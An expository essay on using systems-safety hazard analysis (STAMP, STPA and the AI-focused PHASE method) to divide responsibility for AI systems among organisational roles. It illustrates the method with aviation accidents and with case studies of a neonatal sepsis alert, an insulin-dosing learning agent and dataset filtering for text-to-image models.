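# Using systems-safety hazard analysis to divide accountability for AI systems across organisational roles

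## Safety as control, and why responsibility for AI systems is hard to place

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to work out how a system could cause harm, and what would prevent it, before anything goes wrong. They rely on it for nuclear power plants and passenger aircraft. In the early 2000s, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a new basis for it. She treated an accident as a failure of control, meaning that somebody or something should have kept the system out of a dangerous condition and did not. Analysts using her approach map who controls each part of a system, what actions they can take and what information they act on. Researchers have since applied the approach to artificial intelligence, where companies often struggle to say who is responsible for keeping each part of a system safe.

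### Dispersed responsibility in AI development

Few AI products have a single maker. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, describe how a camera system that looks for people at the perimeter of a power plant might be built. Academics publish a detection method. Somebody develops it into a free pretrained model in an open-source library, a systems integrator trains that model again on site, and the plant's own staff may adapt it further. In a large company, the product would also pass through data, model, product, legal and safety teams. Suppose the cameras miss a person at dusk because most of the library's training images showed daylight scenes, and nobody at the plant knew this. It is hard to name anyone who did their job badly, since the academics reported their method's accuracy honestly, the library worked as documented, the integrator met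 the contract, and the guards trusted a system that had passed its acceptance test.

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who work in such chains, from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but tended to think that someone else in the chain should deal with it. One compared the work to making pipe-making equipment, which a buyer then used for gun barrels: "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun." An engineer who assembled machine-translation demonstrations from existing components did not accept full responsibility for the underlying framework, and expected the client who deployed the service to answer for the result. At a firm that sold virtual-reality software to defence clients, a technical lead was glad that programme managers stood between the engineers and the users.

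Part of the explanation is modularity, the practice of splitting software into self-contained parts so that a programmer can work on one without knowing how the others work inside. It lets many people build on each other's work quickly, but it also gives them an acceptable reason not to look beyond their own module. The rest is how organisations are run. One interviewee had no working time for responsible AI, and nobody more senior had asked for any. Another learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of the team's large contracts over ethical concerns. This interviewee agreed with the decision but regretted having had no chance to take part in it.

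Twenty-seven interviews, some with people recruited from the researchers' own contacts, cannot show how common these attitudes are, and they predate ChatGPT. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still cites them to argue that people answer only for the components they directly control. The interviews also suggest that people far up the chain may have some control over distant harms even when they feel that they have none. One team removed parts of its tooling that would have made it too easy to turn face detection (is this a face?) into face recognition (whose face is it?), although a determined customer could still do it with more work.

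Many large companies have appointed responsible-AI staff to handle work that no other team covers. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners in 19 organisations, who described the same gap. People were unsure whose job the work was, some of it was not done, and those who could raise a concern often had no power to make decisions. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) are more specific in *From Silos to Systems*: practitioners lack a systematic way to get from a particular harm to the means of reducing it, and the groups that jointly build a system may rarely interact. In *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster also includes lack of power to act among four common barriers drawn from the wider literature.

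Declaring that everyone shares responsibility probably makes it harder to place. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), sharing responsibility among roles, teams and levels dilutes accountability until nobody in particular has to answer for the outcome. Better documentation would only partly help. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the final user may not know about a risk: suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, a supplier may not realise it has created a risk, or the risk may come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and appear only in use. No supplier can disclose this last kind of risk, because it does not exist in any single component. The paper proposes allocating responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. That seems right, but someone first has to determine these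 for each actor.

### From failing parts to inadequate control

Leveson (2026) points out in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most of the tools safety engineers use for such questions are 50 to 70 years old. These tools begin by breaking the system into parts. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the engineer lists the components, asks how each could fail and traces the effects of each failure. In fault tree analysis, the engineer starts from the accident, works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it, and combines their probabilities. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for practitioners, illustrate this approach with a tank that bursts. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the operating pressure ruptures it, and fragments injure someone. Breaking this chain at any point, for example with thicker steel or a barrier around the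 tank, would prevent the injury.

The arithmetic works only if the parts behave independently, act the same alone as they do in the whole, and do not feed back on one another. If failures A and B are independent, the chance of both is P(A) × P(B). If A always causes B, the chance of both is P(A), which may be thousands of times larger. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft whose manufacturer estimated that its lithium-ion battery cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had fans and valves to clear the smoke, but the same malfunction shut down the unit that powered them.

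Software and people fit the scheme even less well. A pump wears out at a measurable rate, whereas a program makes the same error whenever the same conditions arise, and may still be meeting its specification. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in this way. The flight software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs signalled a landing. Unfolding the legs normally produced false signals in those sensors, but the software requirements didn't mention this, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running yet. The software engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The engines stopped 40 metres above the surface, although the legs, sensors and program had all behaved as expected.

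Leveson's alternative is STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. In STAMP, safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact and cannot be found by inspecting any single part. Accidents happen when control over the parts and their interactions is inadequate. Control includes mechanical interlocks, maintenance procedures, regulations and company incentives, and component failure is one of the things it has to handle. Leveson and Thomas accept that the older assumptions were accurate enough for the electromechanical systems of the past and still hold for certain properties of newer systems, but they argue that safety is no longer one of those properties in systems full of software and people. AI products seem to be a clear example. Modularity rests on much the same assumption as part-by-part hazard analysis, that one can deal with a component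 properly without knowing the rest of the system.

### One control loop and its vocabulary

For example, an aircraft that has just landed must stop before the runway ends. The *loss*, an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, is death or injury. A *hazard* is a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. In this case, the hazard is that the aircraft slows down too little. It counts as a hazard even if the field beyond the runway is empty and nobody is hurt, because the designers can influence braking but have little influence over what lies outside the airport. The *safety constraint* is the opposite of the hazard, stated as a condition the system must maintain. Here, the aircraft must decelerate within a stated time after landing and at no less than a stated rate.

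A *controller* is a person, team, organisation or machine that enforces such a constraint on the behaviour of something else. In the handbook's version of this example, one controller is an automatic brake unit. Its *control action* is to apply the brakes, and to pulse them if the wheels skid. *Feedback* is the information that returns from the controlled process, in this case wheel speeds. The unit uses it to maintain a *process model*, a representation of what it controls, which needs to contain little more than whether the aircraft has landed and whether it is skidding. A *safety requirement*, such as "pulse the brakes in a skid", specifies what one component must do so that the constraint holds.

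The flight crew, in turn, control the brake unit. They arm it, watch for fault messages, and can switch it off and brake manually. A person's process model is a mental model, but the loop is otherwise the same. Stacking these loops produces a *control structure*, a hierarchical map of the controllers within the boundary the analyst has chosen, with control actions running down the page and feedback running up.

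A Tupolev landing in Moscow in 2012 shows how such a loop can go wrong. Airliners have thrust reversers to help them stop, and software keeps these from deploying in flight, which would be dangerous. The aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that register weight on the wheels did not activate and the reversers stayed shut. The pilots believed that the reversers would deploy as usual. With little runway left, they called for high engine power, which drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment. No component had failed, but the crew's mental model and the logic of the landing switches both failed to match the aircraft's actual state, and nobody corrected either in time.

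The same diagram can describe an office. A product manager approves a dataset (a control action), receives test results (feedback) and holds some belief about what the data contain (a process model), which may be as wrong as the pilots' was. Three terms that people often use interchangeably need separate definitions here. *Responsibility for control* is a role's standing duty to enforce a given safety constraint, such as the crew's duty to monitor the braking and take over if the unit malfunctions. *Authority* is the power to take the control action that the duty requires; the crew have it because they have a switch. *Accountability* is the obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, and it may fall on people who had very little responsibility for control or authority. Some teams in the study by Widder and Nafus handed their ethics paperwork to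 contractors, who presumably had no say over whether the product shipped.

Leveson and Thomas report that drawing the control structure is sometimes enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller who lacks the feedback needed to choose an action, or feedback that goes to someone who cannot act on it. They also warn that an arrow on the diagram shows that a channel exists but does not guarantee obedience. The rest of the analysis examines whether the channel is used properly.

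This is in tension with the interview research. Widder and Nafus object to ethics checklists that presuppose a view of the whole chain, because the people filling them in have no such view, and a control structure is also a view of the whole chain. The objection has less force here because the diagram also records what each controller cannot see. But someone still has to draw the diagram, and while a manager could have the standing to do so inside one company, it is not obvious that anyone does across a supply chain of five firms and an open-source library.

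### How system safety reached AI

Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, argued that methods based on failure events have a limited ability to account for complex human decisions, software errors and the organisational sources of risk. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) developed STAMP at length. The theory was useful beyond machinery because of its broad scope. In a passage quoted in *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016), Leveson locates inadequate control at every level of the structures that develop a system and those that operate it. The same analysis can therefore cover missed instructions to both programmers and pilots.

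Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, applied the book's lessons to AI governance in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022). He criticised AI safety research for focusing largely on the model's objective function, inputs and parameters. The chapter's first example is software that predicts criminal activity. Developers can adjust its outputs to satisfy some measure of fairness, but if the police already patrol certain neighbourhoods more heavily, they will go on making more arrests there. Those arrest records may then become training data for the next version, creating a feedback loop that adjusting the model cannot break because the loop also depends on what the police do.

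Dobbe also set out four conditions that control theory places on any controller. It needs a goal, including the constraints to enforce; the ability to affect the process; the ability to observe it; and a model of how it behaves. These conditions are a reasonable test of a job description. For example, an analyst who must keep private data out of a training set has a goal, but does not meet the second and third conditions if they can neither hold back the release nor inspect the set.

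The chapter applies the idea of constraints to a crash in Florida in May 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot struck a lorry crossing the highway and the Tesla's driver died. Tesla first said that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the white trailer against a bright sky. The National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged errors by both drivers, but found that the car's design had permitted long periods of inattention and that its automation could not identify a crossing lorry. Dobbe infers two missing constraints: the design should have prevented prolonged disengagement, and the vision system should have either detected such a lorry or operated only where its errors could not be dangerous. Both place responsibility on the manufacturer, whatever the drivers did. Dobbe also called it naive to expect these strategies to apply straightforwardly to AI, given how flexible the technology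 is. Dobbe's later work with Rismani and Moon adapts Leveson's hazard analysis, STPA, into PHASE, a procedure for AI systems.

The argument then turned to policy. In early 2025, 96 experts published the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them. Dobbe (2025) replied within about a week in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. He acknowledges that the report mentions system safety, but objects that its glossary leaves the user out of the definition of a system and defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe argues that this confuses safety with reliability, which a single component can have. Accurate facial recognition is reliable but dangerous in malicious hands. Aviation weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying stays safe because crews receive new measurements and train for sudden changes.

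Dobbe concludes from this that no AI model can be safe in isolation and that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. The first claim follows from the definitions. The second does not, because the definitions don't make a model unsafe by itself either, so Dobbe further argues that a system for every purpose has no particular context from which anyone could derive its safety requirements. This is a serious difficulty, though perhaps a smaller one for a company that builds a specific product on a general model, because that company does have a context. Developers also still have plenty to do, since the model is the part of the system that they control most directly. Dobbe holds that once a malfunction is foreseeable, those who develop or deploy the system are responsible for preventing its consequences, and lay users should not have to spot it. This does not settle how developers and deployers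 should divide that responsibility.

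## How a hazard analysis assigns responsibility for each part of a system

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis that Leveson built on STAMP. Analysts use it to look for hazards, and it also gives them a division of responsibility, more or less as a by-product. They start from losses and work down to a list of requirements, each assigned to one person, team or machine. Leveson and Thomas describe four steps, which analysts repeat as they learn more about the system.

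### From a loss to a demand on one controller

In the first step, the analysts define the purpose of the analysis. They start from the stakeholders and what each of them values, and produce a short list of losses, hazards and safety constraints, noting which hazard could lead to which loss. In aviation, for example, one hazard is that two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation, and the corresponding constraint is that aircraft must keep that separation. The analysts can add another constraint for when the first is violated, for example that if two aircraft do come too close, something must detect it and keep them from colliding. This step does not yet assign duties to anyone. Leveson and Thomas also advise against naming a device this early, since an analyst who writes "fit a collision-avoidance system" may overlook a better solution.

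Analysts first assign responsibilities in the second step, when they draw the control structure. They use the constraints and what they know about the design or the organisation to map the controllers, control actions and feedback. For each constraint, they ask what each controller must do so that the controllers together enforce it. Leveson and Thomas divide the braking constraint on a landing aircraft among three controllers, none of which could satisfy it alone. The wheel brakes must slow the wheels on command. The automatic brake unit must pass on the crew's braking commands and, if armed, brake by itself on landing. The crew must decide when and how to brake, and must supervise the automatic brake unit.

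The rest of the map shows what these duties require, such as the wheel speeds that reach the brake unit and the crew's fault messages and off switch. Analysts who start with the duties have to ask what each one requires before they move on, which writers of job descriptions often do not do.

The control actions on the map are the input to the third step. Its output is a list of *unsafe control actions*, each with a matching requirement. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, which a product manager's approval of a dataset can illustrate:

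- The controller does not give it when it is needed. The manager never approves a corrected dataset, so the engineers go on using the faulty one.
- The controller gives it when it causes a hazard. The manager approves a dataset that still contains patients' names.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order. The manager approves the dataset before the privacy check has finished.
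- The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long. The manager leaves a temporary permission to use the data in force after the trial has ended.

Leveson and Thomas describe these categories as provably complete, but that completeness covers only the form of the action. Analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which the action would be dangerous, and no scheme can guarantee that they will.

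A well-formed statement of an unsafe control action has five parts: the source, the type, the control action, the context and a link to the hazard. In "the automatic brake unit provides the brake command during a normal take-off", the unit is the source, "provides" is the type, the brake command is the control action and the take-off is the context. The analyst then adds the link, which is the number of the hazard. Here, the hazard is that the aircraft slows down when it is already too fast to stop safely. The context must describe actual conditions, not what the controller believes. An analyst should not write that the unit brakes "when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing", because the belief is a cause and belongs in the fourth step.

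The analyst inverts the statement to get a requirement: the brake unit must not provide the brake command during a normal take-off. The requirement belongs to the controller named in the statement, even if there is a safeguard elsewhere. For example, the crew can brake by hand if the unit fails to brake on landing, but the analyst still lists the unit's failure and requires the unit to brake. Many of the developers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed expected somebody further along the chain to deal with harm, but under this rule they would still have been responsible for their own part.

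In the fourth step, the analysts use the unsafe control actions and the map to produce *loss scenarios*, which explain why a controller might act unsafely, or why a good command might have no effect, as when the brakes work but the wheels slide on a wet runway. A controller may act unsafely because it has broken down, its rule for deciding is flawed, another controller gave it an unsafe instruction, or its process model is wrong. In one of the handbook's scenarios, a crew see a fault message and leave the brake unit on because the operating procedures did not tell them to switch it off. The third step gave the crew a duty, and this scenario points to another for whoever writes the procedures. Analysts who stopped after the third step would tend to place their demands on the people closest to the accident.

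### Whether a role can carry its responsibility

Assigning someone a duty achieves little if they cannot perform it. Rismani and colleagues include in PHASE Dobbe's four conditions for any controller: a goal, the ability to act on the process, the ability to observe it and an adequate model of it. Outside AI, Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013) wrote about safety management with nuclear power in mind and arrived at a very similar list: a system model, observability, controllability and a preference function, which serves roughly the same purpose as the goal.

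The 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, in southern Germany, shows how to use the conditions as a test. A Swiss air traffic control centre was handling both aircraft. The controller on duty had a clear goal of keeping them apart, and he could act on it by instructing the pilots. But maintenance work had disabled the audible conflict warning, and he did not know it was off. His equipment also could not receive the advice that TCAS, the aircraft's own collision-avoidance system, was giving the pilots. He therefore met neither the observability condition nor the model condition, since he believed his alarm was working. Leveson and Thomas note that he could have adjusted his behaviour if he had known the alarm was off.

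An analyst who finds a condition missing can either supply it or move the responsibility to a role that has it. In this case, supplying it is easier, because it only means that whoever switches off an alarm must tell the person relying on it. A role can also have a safety goal along with a stronger competing one. Leveson and Thomas describe a composite of several real engineering companies, which rewards project managers more for keeping to schedule and budget than for quality and safety.

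None of the four conditions explicitly requires enough time to do the work. A reviewer may have the right to inspect a dataset and the knowledge to judge it, but only an afternoon to do it. It seems best to interpret the conditions on action and observation as requiring enough time, so that an inspection counts as available only if the reviewer can finish it before the release.

### Gaps, overlaps and conflicts

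An analyst finds gaps by tracing every constraint to at least one responsibility, and every responsibility to a control action and the feedback it needs. If any of these links is missing, there is a gap. In the composite company, everyone assumes that four managers at the same level coordinate projects among themselves, but none of them has been assigned that responsibility. The only person above all four is the president, and Leveson and Thomas doubt that a president should be coordinating projects.

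An overlap appears on the map as two controllers with arrows to the same process and none to each other. It may be deliberate, so that any of several operators can abort a dangerous operation without waiting for permission. The danger is that each operator assumes another has acted. In one scenario from the handbook's analysis of factory maintenance, a worker leaves a machine energised because she believes a colleague has already cut the power. Putting one controller above the other makes the duties clearer, but it slows the response and leaves the upper controller dependent on the lower one. The choice therefore depends on whether it is worse for two people to act or for nobody to act. For an AI product, it might make sense to let any of several reviewers stop a release but to make only one responsible for approving it.

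In a conflict, two controllers can give the same process incompatible commands. The pilots over Überlingen had instructions from the ground and from TCAS. The designers of TCAS had foreseen this and decided that pilots should follow TCAS while the co-pilot told the ground by radio. This arrangement relied on two people being on duty in the control centre and on airlines training their pilots to put TCAS first. But for some time only one person had been on duty at night, and for a long time the airline involved had not been training its pilots this way. It seems that either nobody had the job of checking or whoever had it was not doing it. The rule for resolving the conflict depended on this responsibility, which was missing one level higher up. An analyst who finds a conflict therefore has to ask both which controller should prevail and who makes sure that everyone knows.

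### The sepsis alert, from loss to responsible role

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to a machine-learning model that a Dutch hospital was developing for very premature babies. The model estimates a baby's risk of late-onset sepsis, a severe infection that appears after the first week of life, before clinicians suspect it. Sepsis is hard to diagnose early because its signs resemble those of other conditions and a blood culture detects it only at a late stage. Physicians often give antibiotics on suspicion, but these can also harm the infant. At the time of the analysis, the model was running in the background for research and clinicians were not using it for diagnosis, so the findings about clinical use are based on simulated practice.

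The analysts mapped data collection, model development and clinical use separately. They found nine unsafe control actions in data collection and twelve in each of the other two. The clinical ones concern the physician's orders to the laboratory, the physician's diagnosis and prescription, and the system's alarms to the physician. PHASE's guidance does not cover writing safety requirements, so the published case stops at loss scenarios. The hazards and loss scenarios in the table come from that analysis. The constraints, requirements and roles are inferred from it using the inversions described above, as is the unsafe action in the privacy row.

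| Loss and hazard | Safety constraint | Unsafe control action | Loss scenario | Safety requirement | Responsible role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or injury: the training data include variables that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis | Training data must contain only what staff would know before suspecting sepsis | The data team selects such a variable as a model input | The team did not ask physicians what data the model needed | Have a physician review each variable before training begins | Data processing team |
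| Loss of privacy: the training data break privacy rules | Training data must comply with privacy rules | The data team extracts records that still identify infants | The hospital's anonymisation practice is inadequate | Check anonymisation before extracting any record | Unclear: the map omits the staff who oversee privacy |
| Death or injury: the model does not perform well enough | The model must meet its performance requirements | The data scientist tunes the model for overall accuracy when early detection matters more | The data scientist chose the target without timely advice from clinicians | Agree the target with physicians before tuning | Data scientist |
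| Death or injury: the physician diagnoses sepsis too late | Physicians must diagnose sepsis in time to treat it | The physician does not order a blood culture when the infant needs one | No alarm sounded, and the physician took this to mean low risk | Order the test on clinical signs even without an alarm | Physician |
| Death or injury: the physician diagnoses sepsis too late | Physicians must diagnose sepsis in time to treat it | The system raises too many alarms when the risk is low | Physicians begin to ignore alarms or turn them off | Keep false alarms below an agreed rate | Data scientist, for the software |

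The first row concerns training a model on tests that physicians order only when they are worried, a mistake that is easy to make and hard to notice. The model will learn to recognise when a physician is already worried, so it will appear to perform well but fail to give earlier warnings.

The analysis makes no one clearly responsible for privacy. Its list of losses includes privacy, but it leaves out the people who make sure that the hospital's researchers follow privacy protocols. The omission may only be a simplification, but tracing responsibility for each loss reveals it immediately, which is a point in the procedure's favour. The map also shows the data collection team and the data processing team as two controllers, but in this project they were the same people, so any check that depended on one team catching the other's errors did not exist.

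### Tracing a misdiagnosis

If the alert contributes to a misdiagnosis, an analyst can trace the loss scenario back through the maps. The fault may lie in data collection, if the training data lacked a condition particular to the ward and there was no feedback between the data team and the model team (in STPA's terms, a missing feedback loop). It may lie in the model, if poor training left it with a bad rule for raising alarms (an inadequate control algorithm). Or it may lie in clinical use, if the physician did not understand what the alarm meant (an incorrect process model). Each of these faults leads the analyst to a different role.

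A delay may also have more than one cause. Suppose the training data included very few infants on a certain kind of breathing support. The alert stays silent for one of these infants, and the physician, who doesn't know about this limitation, takes the silence as reassurance and postpones the test. Better data would probably have prevented the delay, and so would a physician who knew when to distrust the system. The data team was responsible for the data, and whoever trains physicians to use the alert was responsible for teaching them its limits. Neither failure fully excuses the other. Rismani and colleagues observe that an audit of the model alone could report acceptable performance and miss this sort of problem.

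The trace identifies each place where control was inadequate but does not weight them, so a hospital board or a court cannot use it to determine how much of the harm to attribute to each role. The alert was not in clinical use, so nobody has yet tried the trace on a real misdiagnosis there.

### What changes when the alert becomes mandatory

The analysts drew two versions of the clinical map. In the first, physicians may use the alert or ignore it. The physician is at the top, and the system sends the alert up as feedback, like a thermometer reading. In the second, the hospital requires physicians to follow the alert. The alert is now a control action because it constrains what physicians do, so the software moves above the physician on the map, even if its code stays the same.

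Responsibility should move as well. A physician can reasonably answer for the response to a false alarm only when free to disregard it, so a rule that requires action on every alarm removes that responsibility, at least for the decisions it covers. The duty to keep false alarms from causing unnecessary treatment then belongs to those who build and adjust the software, and to whoever made its use mandatory. The analysis lists hospital management as a stakeholder but does not place it on the clinical map as a controller, even though the order to use the alert is itself a control action and probably the most consequential one. An analyst who wanted to divide responsibility as well as find hazards would have to add management to the map as a controller.

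Leveson and Thomas tell beginners that confusing control with feedback usually matters little, because an analyst who misses a problem in the third step will find it in the fourth. That seems right for finding hazards, but it is less reassuring for assigning responsibility. If the alarm is treated as a control action, a false alarm produces a requirement on the alert system, whereas if it is treated as feedback, the same false alarm first appears as an explanation of the physician's mistake. Real hospitals may fall between these two cases, for example by letting physicians override an alert but requiring a written justification each time.

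### The insulin case and machines that act alone

Rismani and colleagues also studied a Canadian research project with no person between the model and the patient, unlike the sepsis case, where a physician always fills that role. The project's researchers wanted to control an artificial pancreas (a glucose sensor combined with an insulin pump) using reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. They hoped to fit the dose to each patient, because clinical trials exclude many people and the standard doses suit those who resemble the participants.

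On the map of the working device, the learning agent controls how much insulin the pump delivers and when, and the sensor sends the patient's glucose readings to the agent. The patient is the only human on the map and controls nothing. They have no direct path to the pump or the agent, so if they feel unwell, they can signal it only through their glucose level. The analysts found 17 unsafe control actions, such as an excessive dose, a late dose, or an inaccurate sensor reading sent to the agent.

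In a sense the agent meets the criteria for a controller. Its reward supplies a goal, it can change the dose, it observes glucose, and it has learned some model of how the patient responds. It can therefore have responsibility for control, as this analysis uses the term, but accountability has to rest with people because the agent cannot explain itself to anyone who could impose consequences on it. The analysts listed seven loss scenarios, including a badly designed reward, poor training, a faulty sensor and a damaged pump. All seven concern the design, manufacture or condition of the device, which suggests that the people responsible for those should be accountable.

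In the first of two further maps, the developer is the main controller and chooses the reward, the simulated patients, the inputs and the time of testing, with advice from a physician. Choosing a reward that favours quick falls in glucose over the patient's long-term health would be an unsafe control action by the developer, perhaps taken years before the harm. In the second map, physicians decide which patients should have the device, and caregivers step in when something goes wrong. One hazard in this map is that the physician cannot monitor the patient. So when a machine acts alone, responsibility shifts to the people who designed it and those who prescribe and supervise it.

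An obvious way to fill the missing path from the patient is to require a button that stops the pump. But the button would make the patient responsible for stopping a wrong dose, and low blood sugar can cause confusion just when the patient should press it. Before relying on the button, the designers would have to show that patients can recognise a wrong dose in time, or else give the duty to a caregiver with an alarm.

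It is also uncertain how well the developer can meet the condition of having an adequate model. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, explain that a learned controller's decision rule is spread across a neural network, so analysts cannot take it apart and examine each control action as they would in ordinary software. Examining every possible situation at once soon becomes unmanageable. They trained a simulated drone on the whole task of delivering packages in a forest, but tested it in separate phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. Their method is to disturb the drone's sensors, motors and surroundings and see where it fails.

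The results lead to two kinds of requirement. If wind makes landings dangerous, the developer can add more wind to the training and penalise hard touchdowns. The tests also identify limits within which the drone has performed safely, and the operator would presumably be responsible for keeping to them. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee for an arbitrary network. The developer knows how the controller behaved in the tests, but the designer of a brake unit knows much more about how that unit will behave.

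### What PHASE changes in STPA

Rismani and colleagues developed PHASE from the sepsis and insulin cases and a third case about text-to-image models. PHASE keeps STPA's four steps but changes how analysts carry them out.

The first change is to widen the range of losses. PHASE prompts analysts to consider poor performance and what it calls sociotechnical harms, such as loss of privacy or justice, as well as death, injury and damage. STPA already allowed this, and Leveson and Thomas include the loss of sensitive information and of customer satisfaction among their examples. But most STPA guidance concerns aircraft, power plants and similar systems, and an analyst who copies its examples will copy their narrower range of losses. The choice of losses affects who appears on the map. If privacy had not been listed, nobody would have noticed that the hospital's privacy staff were missing from it.

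PHASE also has analysts draw the system's boundaries around processes, such as preparing data or using the product, rather than around the model. Developers can choose the data and the design but have little direct control over what the model learns, so a boundary around the model alone would contain few people who could be given a duty. This departs from earlier practice. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, and 29 of them modelled only the system in operation. Qi and colleagues object that the root of a failure may lie in the data, the training or the model's architecture, so they would include those who own the data, train the model and deploy it. An analysis that begins at deployment cannot assign responsibility to a data team.

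The third change is to let a component's role vary with its context, as the alert's role does when a hospital makes the alert mandatory. The fourth is to add loss scenarios in which retraining, an update or a new use changes the system's capabilities and the safeguards do not keep up. Rismani and colleagues say that traditional STPA does not usually consider such scenarios. This slightly overstates what PHASE adds, since Leveson and Thomas already mention control algorithms that become inadequate over time and insist on a new hazard analysis before any planned change. But AI products do change unusually often, so somebody needs a standing duty to reopen the analysis after each update and revise the map of responsibilities to match the current product.

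Rismani and colleagues claim that PHASE lets analysts find hazards that arise from the whole system, consider social causes of harm, trace a chain of accountability from a harm to those who can reduce it, and monitor for new hazards as the system changes. They acknowledge that the first benefit comes from STPA itself. Their evidence comes from their own work on three cases and from trials in a graduate course and workshops, which they used to improve the guidance. They did not compare teams that used PHASE with teams that did not, so their evidence supports claims about what the method makes possible but does not show that it has achieved these benefits in a company.

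The third benefit matters most here, and the sepsis case supports much of it. The records connect an infant's death or injury to a particular choice by a particular team. But accountability also depends on who may demand an explanation from the data team and what happens if the explanation is poor. The maps show only who controls what, so an organisation has to settle those two questions separately.

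### Collaboration and influence

Most arrows on a control structure represent control or feedback, but much of what people do at work is neither. Rismani and colleagues note that the method captures collaborative decisions and social influence poorly. In the sepsis project, physicians and developers worked together to make the model useful on the ward. The analysts drew this as a sideways arrow, because PHASE treats an exchange between collaborators as information that doesn't constrain anyone. The third step covers only control actions, so it leaves out such exchanges.

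Collaborations can reappear in the fourth step. Many of the loss scenarios for the sepsis model involve developers who made a decision without timely advice from clinicians, so the analysts did notice missing collaboration, but they recorded it as a cause of the developer's unsafe action. The requirement that naturally follows is that the developer must consult the physician, who has no matching duty to reply. This has some advantage for accountability, since a meeting that everyone is responsible for arranging may never take place. It is less fair when the two made the decision together, or when the physician was too busy to answer.

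Influence is harder to place on the map. Leveson and Thomas reserve "control" for purposeful decisions in pursuit of a goal, usually with authority and some supervision. A pilot who declares an emergency can make air traffic control respond, but does not control it. They do count managers' priorities and an organisation's incentives as control, so an analyst can map a bonus for early release. But the map has no arrow for the influence of a respected senior physician who tells colleagues over lunch that the alert is useless. If those colleagues then ignore a true alarm, the analysis can explain it as correct feedback that they disregarded. This places the fault in the colleagues' process models and assigns no responsibility to the physician who changed their minds.

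Analysts can fix part of this by also writing duties for the sideways arrows, stating who must consult whom, by when, and who decides if they disagree. Leveson and Thomas do something similar for their composite company. They assign technical decisions to an independent technical authority, so that the project manager's concern with schedule doesn't drive them, and require someone senior to the project manager to settle disputes between the two. In the hospital, a named clinical lead could be responsible for resolving disagreements between physicians and developers over the alert's threshold. The map would still omit the senior physician's lunchtime remarks, but the clinical lead could at least have a duty to find out why colleagues had stopped responding to alarms.

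## How safety requirements pass from responsible-AI analysts to product managers and data scientists

In the sepsis project, physicians could tell the developers directly what the model needed, but in a large company, the person who knows what would make a dataset dangerous may never meet the person who prepares it. Rismani and colleagues describe such an arrangement in the third PHASE case, on text-to-image models. These models learn to generate pictures from written descriptions by training on very large collections of images paired with text. A responsible-AI analyst decides what the training data must include and exclude, then gives these requirements to a product manager, who passes them on to the data scientists.

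### The handover as a control loop

On a control structure, the analyst sits above the product manager, who sits above the data scientists, who sit above the dataset. The analyst sets a requirement, the product manager turns it into a task with a deadline, and the data scientists choose the filters that remove unwanted pairs. For the loop to work, information about the finished dataset has to travel back up to the analyst, but the map has no feedback from the data scientists to the analyst. The analyst has a goal and some means of acting on it but cannot observe the result, and so does not meet one of Dobbe's four conditions for a controller. If the data scientists misread the requirement, or drop a filter because it runs too slowly, the analyst will still believe that the dataset is clean.

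It is also unclear how much the analyst controls. Rismani and colleagues write that the analyst provides "input on safety requirements" to product managers. In PHASE an input, unlike a control action, does not bind the person who receives it. If the product manager may set the requirement aside when time is short, the analyst is an adviser, and responsibility for the dataset's safety rests with a product manager who may not know they have it. A company could settle this with a sentence or two in its procedures saying whether a dataset requirement binds the product team and who may waive it.

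### Late requirements and missing context

The detailed results use a simpler map in the paper's supplement. Its two human controllers are a responsible machine learning team, which sets the requirements, and a product team, which designs the filters and chooses their thresholds. Its one automated controller is the filter. Because this map does not separate the product manager from the data scientists, it cannot show a requirement changing between them. An analyst at a real company would probably want both levels of detail.

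The analysts listed three hazards for data processing. The resulting dataset might contain poor-quality pairs, contain harmful content, or lack diverse representation. They identified six control actions and examined the four that concerned processing rather than collecting source data. Two of these belong to the responsible-ML team, which sets requirements for filtering and for the dataset's other properties. The other two belong to the product team, which designs new filters and selects thresholds.

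Analysing these four actions produced 22 unsafe control actions. In several, the responsible-ML team gives its requirements too late or not at all, which could lead to any of the three hazards. Others involve filters that remove too much, leaving a small and less varied dataset, or too little, letting harmful images through. Some filters also rely on unexamined assumptions, such as a narrow definition of harmful material.

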